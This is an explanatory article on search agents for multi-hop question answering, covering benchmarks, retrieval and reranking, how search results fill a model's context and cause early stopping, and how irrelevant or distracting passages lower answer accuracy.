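# Noisy search results in multi-hop question answering, and whether reranking the evidence helps

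## How a language model searches for the answer to a multi-hop question

A multi-hop question requires facts from two or more documents, and often one fact is needed to know what to look for next. Language models now handle many such questions by acting as *search agents*, which alternate between reasoning and issuing search queries until they give an answer. Everything a search returns goes into the model's *context*, the text it can read at a given step, and most of the returned text is irrelevant to the answer. How much harm the irrelevant text does, and how much of that harm better ordering can prevent, depends on how the searches work.

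"In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" is a two-hop question that Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, use to show why one search is not enough. Lost Gravity is a roller coaster at Walibi Holland, a theme park in the Netherlands. An agent might start with the query "Lost Gravity roller coaster manufacturer". The Wikipedia article on the ride comes back, and with it, probably, the article on the park and the one on Condor, an older coaster there that the Dutch company Vekoma built. None of these gives Lost Gravity's country of manufacture, but the first names the maker, Mack Rides. That name is the linking fact. The agent can now search for "Mack Rides", read that it is a German company with its headquarters in Waldkirch, and answer "Germany". (Strictly, that is where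 the company sits and not necessarily where anyone welded the track. The question treats the two as the same.)

The original question and the article on Mack Rides have almost no words in common and cover different topics, so a search on the question alone is unlikely to find the article. A model that stopped after the first search would have three articles in its context that mention the Netherlands, the wrong answer.

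The articles on Lost Gravity and Mack Rides are the *evidence documents* because each supports a step of the answer. The Mack Rides article is also the *gold document*, which contains the final answer. The Condor article is a *distractor* because it looks relevant to the query but supports no step of the answer, and it may mislead the model.

### The loop

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, write the process down formally. With slightly different letters it goes like this. Let $x$ be the question and $c_t$ the context at step $t$, with $c_1 = x$. The model $M$ reads the context and produces a reasoning step $s_t$, followed by either a final answer or a query $q_t$:

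$$(s_t, q_t) = M(c_t)$$

A search function $f$ takes the query and returns a ranked list, of which the agent sees the top $k$ entries. This text is the *observation* $o_t = f(q_t)$. All of it joins the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, s_t, q_t, o_t)$$

In the roller coaster example, $o_1$ holds the three articles, $s_2$ is the inference that Mack Rides made the ride, $q_2$ is the query about Mack Rides, and the run ends at step 3. No step in the definition removes text, so the Condor article is still there when the model writes its answer. The second query also depends on the first observation through $s_2$, so a bad first batch of results can misdirect every later search.

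The search function starts with a *retriever*, which fetches candidate passages from a corpus. A lexical retriever (BM25 is the standard example) scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, with rare words counting for more. It is good at finding exact names like "Lost Gravity" but poor at finding passages that paraphrase the query. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into vectors, and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can match text with no words in common, but it may also rank highly passages merely on the same subject. A *reranker* is a second, slower model that reorders the retriever's top $d$ candidates so that only the best $k$ reach the agent.

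### The test questions

Four of the common test sets draw on Wikipedia. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built the oldest, *HotpotQA*, by showing crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asking for questions that need both. This produced 112,779 questions. *HotpotQA* calls the item that links the two paragraphs a "bridge entity"; Mack Rides is an example. In a sample of 100 questions, 42% required finding the bridge first, while others compared two things or asked for something that fits several descriptions. The test set has an easy form, with the two evidence paragraphs shuffled among eight distractors, and a hard form, which requires searching the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

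*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions generated from templates and a database of facts. Some have the same form as the Lost Gravity question ("Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?"). Others leave the middle step unstated. For example, a question about Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather requires first finding out who his mother was. The longest kind compares two facts that each take two steps to find, such as the birth dates of two films' directors, and needs four articles.

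Some questions that look multi-hop can be answered without every hop. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a HotpotQA question about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. Only one person in the accompanying paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first hop. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability $p$, independently, and can guess the last hop without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Working through all $k$ hops succeeds with probability at most $p^k$, which falls as $k$ grows, while the shortcut succeeds with probability $r$ for any $k$. At $p = 0.8$, three hops give 0.51, so a shortcut that works 60% of the time is right more often than reasoning through every hop. To prevent such shortcuts, Trivedi and colleagues composed about 25,000 questions of two to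 four hops from single-hop questions, and filtered out pairs whose second question a trained model could answer with the first answer masked. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" leads through Belfast and Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. Just over half of the 2,417 answerable validation questions have only two hops; *ConRAG* (2026) reports 1,252 with two, 760 with three and 405 with four.

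The fourth set, Bamboogle, collects questions that Google answered incorrectly.

None of the four sets requires much searching. In *Mitigating Context Interference for Reliable and Efficient Search Agents*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 2.5 to 3.4 searches per question for a prompted 7-billion-parameter model and fewer than two for a 3-billion-parameter model. At three passages per search, a run ends with about ten passages or fewer.

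To build *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that people and models both find hard, with short answers that are easy to check. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages together were enough to answer each question, and 830 questions remained. For distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected the pages Google returned, so the distractors are search results for parts of the question rather than random text.

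The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of them gold, and 76.28 negatives. Documents average about 7,800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so Chen and colleagues showed their agents only the first 512 tokens of each of the top five results. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appears within the first 512 tokens of at least one gold document. OpenAI's GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question on this corpus. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) recorded almost 30 for the smaller open model gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting.

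### Scoring answers and searches

*Exact match* is the share of questions for which the model's answer is the same string as the reference answer. It takes little compute but is strict, so "Waldkirch, Germany" is marked wrong if the reference is "Germany". *Accuracy*, the usual measure on BrowseComp-Plus, is the share of questions for which another language model judges the answer correct. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and Sharifymoghaddam and Lin used gpt-oss-120b.

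*Recall*, when unqualified, is the share of the evidence documents that the searches returned over the whole run. In the Lost Gravity example, it is 0.5 after the first search and 1 after the second. Trivedi and colleagues compute it over at most 15 collected paragraphs. Xue and colleagues instead use "recall rate" to mean the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains the correct answer. A run that returned the Mack Rides article but never the one on Lost Gravity would count as a success by their measure, although nothing in the retrieved text connects the ride to the company.

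### One retrieval, fixed alternation and free search

The simplest design searches once, using the question as the query. The system then places the results in the context and prompts the model to answer. For the question about Lost Gravity, this search is likely to retrieve only half the evidence.

IRCoT, proposed by Trivedi and colleagues, alternates between retrieval and reasoning on a fixed schedule. It first retrieves paragraphs using the question as the query. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, which becomes the next query, and the new paragraphs join the collection. For example, "Lost Gravity was manufactured by Mack Rides" would be the second query. The cycle stops when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps, and a separate prompt then produces the answer from the collected paragraphs. Every sentence but the last automatically triggers a search.

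When GPT-3 wrote the sentences, recall rose over a single retrieval by 11.3 points on HotpotQA, 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 12.5 on MuSiQue. Answer F1, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose less, by 7.1, 13.2 and 7.1 points respectively. On another dataset, IIRC, recall rose by 21.2 points but the answers did not improve, probably because GPT-3 already knew the relevant facts.

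*Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets the model decide when to search, without training it to do so. It instructs an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to write a query between special markers whenever it lacks a fact. The system then pauses the model, fetches ten documents from the web and lets it continue. The full Search-o1 design also condenses the documents before they enter the reasoning. Even without that step, letting the model search freely raised average exact match on the four multi-hop sets to 41.8%, from 33.9% with a single retrieval. It made almost no difference on two single-hop sets (47.6% against 47.8%), as one would expect if the benefit comes from following links between facts. The multi-hop gain was uneven, with 2WikiMultiHopQA rising from 35.6% to 58.4% and Bamboogle falling by about three points.

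*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does train the model, using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to reward. It uses the loop described above, with markers around queries, results and the answer. The only reward is for an exact match on the final answer, so a good query is rewarded only when the final answer matches. Training updates exclude the retrieved text because the model did not write it. Without this exclusion, average exact match over seven test sets dropped from 43.1% to 34.3%.

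Jin and colleagues compared the designs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with the same retriever and three passages per search. The figures are exact-match scores, in percent.

| Design | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| IRCoT | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 |
| Search-o1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
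| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |

On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the untrained model did worse with several searches than with one, so repeated searching does not in itself help a model that cannot use it. Training alone does not explain Search-R1's lead, since the same training without search gives much lower scores. The table does not show that IRCoT and Search-o1 are ineffective in general, though. Search-o1's reported gains came with a 32-billion-parameter model, and Trivedi and colleagues found that IRCoT helped even Flan-T5 models, the smallest of which has 0.7 billion parameters. Implementation details also seem to matter a good deal, since Xue and colleagues got 24.6% on HotpotQA from a method they also call IRCoT, with the same model family, size and retriever.

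### Why the corpus has to stand still

Most agents search the live web, where pages change and the ranking method is secret. One agent may beat another because it uses a better search engine. Experimenters also can't compute recall, because they have no list of the web pages that contain the evidence. With a fixed corpus and labelled evidence, they can change one part of the system and keep the rest the same.

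In August 2025, Chen and colleagues varied the retriever and the model separately, using models that newer ones have since overtaken. With GPT-5, replacing BM25 with a dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, raised accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and cut searches from 23.2 to 21.7 per question. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 while keeping the dense retriever lowered accuracy to 35.4%. Small agents score very low on this test. *CAFE* (2026) reports 4.4% exact match for a 7-billion-parameter model before training and 7.7% after.

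On the fixed corpus, searching in a loop also found more of the evidence than a single search. With the whole question as the query, the dense retriever found 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five results and 47.7% in its top hundred. GPT-5, using the same retriever, saw about 109 results over its 22 searches, including repeats, and found 79.0% of the evidence documents.

In the oracle test, the model receives all the labelled evidence and does not search. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5%. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3%, compared with 10.4% when it had to search. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker open models lag mainly in searching, not in answering from evidence. That seems right, but the oracle test removes the distractors as well as the need to search. A model that does well when given only six relevant documents may do badly when those six are among a hundred others, so this comparison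 cannot distinguish evidence the agent never found from evidence it found but failed to use.

A corpus of a hundred thousand documents is also very small compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the corpus to nearly 9.8 million, the dense retriever still beat BM25, but its lead with Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points of accuracy to 1.7. They ran this check only on two weak agents. Larger fixed collections now exist, and *CORE* (2026) tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus questions with a corpus of 553 million documents.

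Scores from different studies are not directly comparable, even when the corpus is fixed. Chen and colleagues report 34.6% accuracy for gpt-oss-20b at its highest reasoning setting, while Sharifymoghaddam and Lin report 41.4% for the same model and setting, with the same questions, documents and retriever. Recall also differed (49.3% against 56.2%), so the choice of judge cannot explain the whole difference. A five-point gain is therefore better evidence when both scores come from the same study.

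## How search results fill the context, and how models fail as it grows

Each search on BrowseComp-Plus returns five results of up to 512 tokens each, which can add 2,560 tokens to the agent's context. gpt-oss-20b makes about 30 searches per question, so search results alone can add roughly 77,000 tokens, more than half of the model's 131,072-token window.

Meng and colleagues point out that the agent's context window would hold only about 16 full documents of average length. At five documents per search, the fourth search would overflow it.

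The model rereads the whole context at every step, so the total number of tokens it reads grows faster than the context itself. Over 30 searches, it reads 2,560 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) tokens of results, or about 1.2 million. Doubling the number of searches roughly quadruples that total.

Runs on the Wikipedia test sets are far shorter. *Finding What Matters* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, caps them at four retrievals of five documents each, or 20 passages in total.

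Liu and Zhu ran six open models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same retriever and measured what filled their contexts (*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, 2026). Search snippets took up 66–85% of the text. Full documents that the agents opened took up 2–16%, and most of the rest was the models' own reasoning.

### How the useful share falls

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, measure how diluted the evidence is with a signal-to-noise ratio. Let $U_t$ be the set of different pages the agent has seen by step $t$, and $G$ the set of gold documents for the question. Then

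$$\text{SNR}_t = \frac{|U_t \cap G|}{|U_t \setminus G| + 1}$$

The numerator counts the gold pages seen so far. The denominator counts all the other pages seen, plus one so that it is never zero. An agent that has seen 10 pages, 2 of them gold, has a ratio of 2/(8 + 1) = 0.22. If it continues until it has seen 50 pages and finds only one more gold page, the ratio falls to 3/(47 + 1) = 0.06, even though the agent has more evidence.

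The ratio is a rough measure. In the Lost Gravity example, it is 0 after the first search and 0.25 once the agent retrieves the Mack Rides article. The article on the ride counts as noise because it does not contain the final answer, even though the agent needed it to find Mack Rides. On an average BrowseComp-Plus question, with 2.9 gold documents among 6.1 evidence documents, an agent that saw all the evidence and nothing else would score only about 0.7. The ratio also does not distinguish harmless pages from misleading ones.

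Zhang and colleagues found that with a dense retriever built for search agents, the ratio starts fairly high and falls as pages accumulate. With BM25, it is low throughout. The ratio falls because later searches add pages but little new evidence. Liu and Zhu found that, depending on the model, 77.5–93.6% of searches added no new evidence document, and roughly half of the evidence documents the agents had found by their 25th search came from the first five.

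### When the window runs out

Context saturation is the point where more search results no longer improve the answer. In the simplest case, the context window fills up and the run ends without an answer.

Meng and colleagues tested whether smaller pieces of text prevent this. They split the BrowseComp-Plus documents into 2.8 million passages of at most 250 words, averaging about 280 tokens. Five passages add about 1,400 tokens per search, a little over half of what five truncated documents can add. The retriever was SPLADE-v3, which matches words as BM25 does but uses a neural network to weight them and add related ones. With passages, gpt-oss-20b finished 98.0% of the questions and answered 51.6% correctly, compared with 82.4% and 47.6% with truncated documents.

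Recall was lower with passages (54.5%) than with documents (62.8%), so the agent answered more questions correctly with passages despite finding less of the evidence. Its finished runs were not more accurate with passages: dividing accuracy by the share of runs finished gives 53% correct, compared with 58% for documents. The questions it failed to finish were probably harder than average, which inflates the document figure. Still, the gain in accuracy with passages seems to come from finishing more runs.

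The second agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, has a window of about 200,000 tokens. It finished about 88% of the questions either way, and passages raised its accuracy by only 1.8 points. These results fit the explanation that the smaller window was the problem for gpt-oss-20b. The completion rate also counts runs that reached the model's output limit, but that limit was the same for both agents.

Extra room in the context window does not make up for weaker retrieval. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, passages raised gpt-oss-20b's completion rate from 82.1% to 96.3%, but recall fell by ten points and accuracy did not improve (41.7% against 42.1%). When Meng and colleagues gave the agent a tool for opening full documents in addition to BM25 passages, completion fell from 96.8% to 87.7% and accuracy from 57.2% to 54.2%. An average document takes up as much context as five or six passage searches. With SPLADE-v3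 and truncated documents, however, the same tool raised accuracy from 47.6% to 52.9%, because the agent could read the text that truncation had removed.

Of the six agents Liu and Zhu tested, Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for search, had the worst context window overflow. It ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, mostly because the window was full. When it did answer, it was right 84.1% of the time. A larger window would probably not raise its overall accuracy to 84%, since the other five agents scored only 10.5–59.0% on the questions where it overflowed.

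Training with a small context window may also make a model search less. *LexiHorizon* (2026) compares training a search agent with budgets of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Under the smaller budget, runs kept hitting the limit, and the agent then wrote much shorter responses, searched much less and gave fewer valid answers.

### When the model stops with room to spare

In the second form of saturation, the model stops searching even though its window still has plenty of room. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four large open models with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. ("Context rot" is the decline in a model's performance as its context grows.) The study left out closed models because their reasoning is usually hidden. The models answered a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions and the xbench-DeepSearch set on the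 live web, and BrowseComp-Plus on its fixed corpus. Each run had up to 100 turns, and most experiments had five repeats.

Xia and colleagues sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Give up:** the agent writes that it cannot solve the problem and offers no clear answer.
- **Uncertain answer:** the agent answers, but its last reasoning mentions conditions it could not confirm.
- **Confident answer:** the agent answers, and its reasoning treats every condition as met.
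- **No answer:** the run reaches the context limit or the turn limit first.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, did the sorting and agreed with human experts on 98.7% of 300 runs.

One of their examples asks who governed a state in 2005, given that the state has its country's lowest population density, shares its state bird with another state and has a border of over 800 km with a neighbour. The agent answered "Frank H. Murkowski", the governor of Alaska, while noting that Alaska shares neither its bird nor a border with another US state. The correct answer is Shilendra Kumar Singh, a governor in India. This is an uncertain wrong answer, and the mismatches the agent noted were good reason to keep searching.

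Xia and colleagues call a run an *inconclusive search failure* if the model gives up or gives a wrong answer it is uncertain about. On BrowseComp, these failures were far more common than confident wrong answers. The figures are percentages of all runs.

| Model | Right | Wrong, confident | Wrong, uncertain | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
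| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 48.2 | 5.2 |

None of these runs ended because it reached a limit. The inconclusive failures together made up 45–58% of runs on BrowseComp, 15–26% on BrowseComp-Plus and 14–22% on xbench-DeepSearch. Confident mistakes were more common in short runs, and most failures in long runs were inconclusive.

At least some of the inconclusive runs stopped too early on questions the model could solve. Xia and colleagues grouped the questions by how often the same model got them right in five attempts. Inconclusive failures were common among the failed runs even for questions the model solved at least four times out of five.

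They also had a model label each step of a run as struggling if it showed repeated failed attempts or no progress. The *struggle score* is the share of steps with that label. Among runs of similar length, inconclusive failures generally became more common as the score rose. Among runs with similar scores, they became more common with length. The first result may partly follow from the definitions, because the labelling instructions count a statement that the model still cannot find the answer as struggling, and a run full of such statements is likely to end with one.

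Xia and colleagues prompted the agent up to twice to keep searching after an inconclusive failure, but this barely changed the failure rate. On BrowseComp, the rate fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. On the other two benchmarks, it changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

### Changing the context instead of the instructions

Xia and colleagues then compared seven ways of shortening the context during a run. Three replace the history with a summary, one at a length limit (32,000 tokens on the two web sets, 96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus), one every ten turns, and one at a struggle score of 0.5 over the last ten turns. Another three delete old search results. The first deletes all but the last result at the length limit, the second keeps only the results of the latest three turns, and the third does the same as the second but also summarises at the length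 limit. The seventh, FoldAgent, lets the main agent hand tasks to sub-agents that return only a summary of what they found.

The first four columns of figures are for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp. The last two give average accuracy over all three test sets. All but the tool calls are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Tool calls | Inconclusive failures | No answer | Average, Qwen3.5-397B | Average, GLM-4.7 |
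|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 35.0 | 21.7 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Summary at length limit | 46.6 | 57.7 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Summary every ten turns | 46.6 | 53.7 | 1.8 | 38.4 | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| Summary when struggling | 45.8 | 53.4 | 4.6 | 37.0 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Discard all but last result | 44.6 | 40.8 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Keep latest three turns | 43.8 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
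| Keep latest three, with summary | 48.2 | 46.8 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| FoldAgent | 54.0 | 57.4 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Every method raised average accuracy for both models, but most of the failures it removed were replaced by failures of another kind. Summarising at the length limit cut inconclusive failures, in which the agent gives up, by 51 points. Accuracy rose by only 11.6 points, and 38% of runs now used up their 100 turns without an answer.

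Lowering the length limit had the same mixed effect. With summarisation, inconclusive failures fell from 20.2% at a limit of 64,000 tokens to 7.2% at 48,000 and 2.4% at 32,000. Accuracy was 45.0%, 45.2% and 46.6% respectively, and these differences are within the variation between repeats. So a shorter context strongly affects when the model stops, but its effect on accuracy is much less certain.

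The best method depends on the model. FoldAgent ranked first of the seven methods with Qwen3.5-397B but last with GLM-4.7. With the stronger GLM-5.0, it again did best on BrowseComp, scoring 60.0%, compared with 54.2% for keeping the latest turns with a summary. Xia and colleagues suggest that delegating tasks well requires a capable agent. Keeping only the latest results while leaving the model's reasoning in place is close to observation masking, which Zhang and colleagues tested across many more models and retrievers.

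The methods also use two to three times as many tool calls on BrowseComp, so the gain might come from more searching rather than a cleaner context. Running the ordinary agent several times on the same question gives a fairer comparison. Xia and colleagues ran it eight times per question, discarded runs that gave up or answered uncertainly, and chose among the rest by majority vote, shortest run or fewest turns. If no confident answer remained, they used all eight runs.

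Filtering out uncertain answers raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points. With majority voting, Qwen3.5-397B went from 52.7% to 62.3% on BrowseComp. The filter also discards correct answers. On BrowseComp-Plus, uncertain answers were right more often than wrong for all four models, and keeping only confident ones would lose about a fifth of Qwen3.5-397B's correct runs. With eight attempts, another run can often give the same answer confidently.

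With similar numbers of tool calls, the best context-management method beat repeated ordinary runs on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, so more searching does not seem to explain the whole gain there. On xbench-DeepSearch, where inconclusive failures are rarer, the repeated ordinary runs did as well or better.

Clearing an agent's context may help partly because the agent starts over. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that clearing all tool calls and restarting from the question raised one agent's accuracy on BrowseComp from 47.0% to 57.6%. The paper argues that an overflowing context is often a sign that the agent chose a poor search plan early on, and that clearing the history removes the plan along with the text.

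### Length, irrelevant text or failed attempts

Xia and colleagues attribute early stopping to the accumulated record of failed attempts. But context length, irrelevant text and failed attempts all increase together during a search, which makes their effects hard to separate. Hard questions also produce long runs, so a link between long contexts and failure may only reflect the difficulty of the questions. The same problem applies to the observation in *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on GLM-5.0, that accuracy falls substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens.

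A long context may be the result of failing to find the evidence rather than the cause, as when an agent gives up after forty fruitless searches. Liu and Zhu found that wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones, and that about half or more of the wrong runs never found a gold document. On 366 questions where only some of the six agents found a gold document, the agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

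Xia and colleagues address part of this by comparing repeated runs on the same question. This rules out the explanation that the model could never solve it, although one run may still have started with worse queries than another. Their tests of context management go further because they change the context while keeping the questions the same. These tests show that the contents of the context affect when the model stops, but the methods remove old text, irrelevant text and failed attempts together.

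Keeping the latest three turns deletes older results but leaves the model's earlier reasoning, including its remarks about failed attempts. In their table, inconclusive failures stayed at 33.8% with this method, compared with about 2% when a summary replaced the history. The difference may arise because the record of failed attempts matters, but context length could explain it equally well, since summarising also holds the context to about 32,000 tokens.

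Outside search, several experiments vary one of these factors at a time. To test length, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts of a problem at the start, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was blank space, and when a mask hid the filler from the model but kept the facts and the question the same distance apart. The effect varied a great deal. On the same test, 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by one point and Claude 3.5's by almost 68.

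Liu (2026) disputes this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. The test hides a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asks for the code. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct 96–100% of the time. Accuracy fell to 11–21% when the filler was instead made of statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code. Hiding the neutral filler with a mask, as Du and colleagues did, lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did not lower it when visible. Liu argues that the mask creates gaps in position that never occur in training, so masking does not measure the effect of length.

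The objection to the masking test is a good one, but Du and colleagues also found losses with visible essays, on problems that require reasoning and not just looking up a code. Length may well matter more for reasoning than for lookup. The competing statements are probably the closer comparison for search agents, because the distractors in BrowseComp-Plus are search results for parts of the question. But Liu tested retrieval only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and a web page about the wrong roller coaster contradicts the evidence less directly than a second code for the same river.

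The best test of how failed attempts affect a model comes from Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*. They ran Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model succeeded in 40.1% of error-free runs and 6.7% of runs where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. To separate the effect of the errors from the difficulty of the tasks, they paused runs partway and inserted either one to three failed actions or neutral text of the same length, without changing the state of the task or the number of remaining actions. Three failed actions lowered success by 8.2–8.8 percentage points, and the matching neutral text lowered it by 5.6–5.9. Across all comparisons, failed actions lowered success by 1.9–3.8 points more than neutral text did, a small fraction of the 33-point gap between error-free and error-heavy runs. A failed action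 is also not quite the same as a search that returns nothing useful.

Models can stop early even when no search has failed. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models enough tokens to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. In some runs, the model ended by writing that the solution would exceed its limits. Such runs made up 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and in them the models overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%. In some settings, newer models still act as if space were short. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) reports that Opus, when free to compress its context at any time, typically first did so with only 16% of a 128,000-token budget in use.

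*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the instructions for office tasks the same while increasing the amount of material the agent had to look through. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 72.0% with 8,000 tokens of material to 21.3% with 256,000 tokens, which was still well within its context window. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls stopped rising for most of the models tested, even though there was more to read. Exploration became less thorough as the context grew, but the tasks also took more work, such as collecting exam dates from more courses.

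A larger context window can still help an agent that uses it. In *EdgeBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks lasting up to 12 hours, Opus 4.8 scored 4 to 6 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with 200,000. The evidence that competing text causes wrong answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that length does. It is less clear why models stop searching early. Settling this would require applying Wang and colleagues' method to a half-finished search, comparing a copy of the run that contains fruitless results with one that contains neutral text of the same length.

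## Why some irrelevant passages mislead the model and others do not

An agent working on the Lost Gravity question may come across four kinds of text that do not give it the answer:

- random text, such as an article on tax law
- on-topic text without an answer, such as a page on how engineers test roller coasters
- text that supports a wrong answer, such as the article on Condor, which names a Dutch manufacturer for another coaster in the same park
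- text that completes only part of the chain, such as the article on Lost Gravity, which names Mack Rides but not the company's country

Even the Lost Gravity article, which the agent needs, can mislead a model that answers too early.

### Scoring how much a passage misleads

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replace such categories with a score. They show a model a question $q$ and a single irrelevant passage $p$, and tell it to answer from the passage or, if the passage holds no answer, to output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

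$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A score of 0.9 for the Condor article would mean that a model shown only that article has a 90% chance of answering instead of abstaining. Calculating the score takes little compute because the model only reads the prompt and doesn't generate any text. To make sure a passage is irrelevant, the team excludes any that contains the reference answer or that a second model judges to imply it.

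The score will also be high if the model ignores the instruction and answers from memory, even if the passage is harmless. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score only to compare passages for the same question, because memory should affect all of them about equally.

On four sets of single-hop questions, irrelevant passages were steadily less misleading, on average, the lower they ranked in the search results. After a reranker reordered the top 20, the irrelevant passages in the top five were even more misleading than those there before. The likely reason is that the retriever, the reranker and the model that answers all favor text resembling an answer to the question, so an irrelevant passage that the first two rank highly tends to mislead the third. Jin, Yoon and colleagues had similarly found in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) that models made more mistakes with irrelevant passages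 from a strong retriever than with those from a weak one.

A better reranker also moves up relevant passages, which this measurement leaves out, so the result does not mean that better ranking makes answers worse. On one of the test sets, Llama-3.1-8B answered 56.7% of questions correctly when its five passages included a relevant one and 12.8% when they did not. Adding a highly distracting passage to the relevant one lowered the same model's accuracy by about seven percentage points. By that rough comparison, a reranker that brought in a missing relevant passage for one question in six would make up for adding a highly distracting passage to every question. The danger is greater when the retriever's candidates include nothing relevant, because the reranker can then only select from irrelevant passages and will tend to select the misleading ones.

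Amiraz and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distractors. Passages merely on a related topic were the least distracting. Passages that offered a wrong answer as a possibility ("may have been") were the most distracting on average. Of the other two types, one described a hypothetical case with a different answer, and the other stated a wrong answer and denied it.

One test question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One generated passage stated that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, gave that film as its answer even though the prompt also contained the correct passage. When the misleading passage was replaced with one about other Willie Nelson songs in films, the model answered correctly.

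Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage, since different models rank passages in much the same order. That seems right about the order, but models can still differ greatly in how often a given passage misleads them. For example, one misleading passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

The definition can also label a passage irrelevant when a multi-hop question needs it. The article on Lost Gravity does not contain the word "Germany", so the test would count it as irrelevant, and the article would get a high score if a model answered "the Netherlands" from it. A filter that removed high-scoring passages might then remove the article that links Lost Gravity to Mack Rides.

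### Adding distractors while the evidence stays in place

An early study, *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), divided irrelevant passages into random ones and distracting ones, which are related to the question but don't contain the answer. Distracting passages lowered the quality of answers, while random passages did not and sometimes raised it.

Amiraz and colleagues repeated the comparison using their score. They put one distractor next to the passage containing the answer, tried both orders and averaged the results. Across seven models, a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one (above 0.8) lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. Larger models lost less accuracy, with the hard distractor causing a drop of 11.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 5.9 for Llama-3.3-70B.

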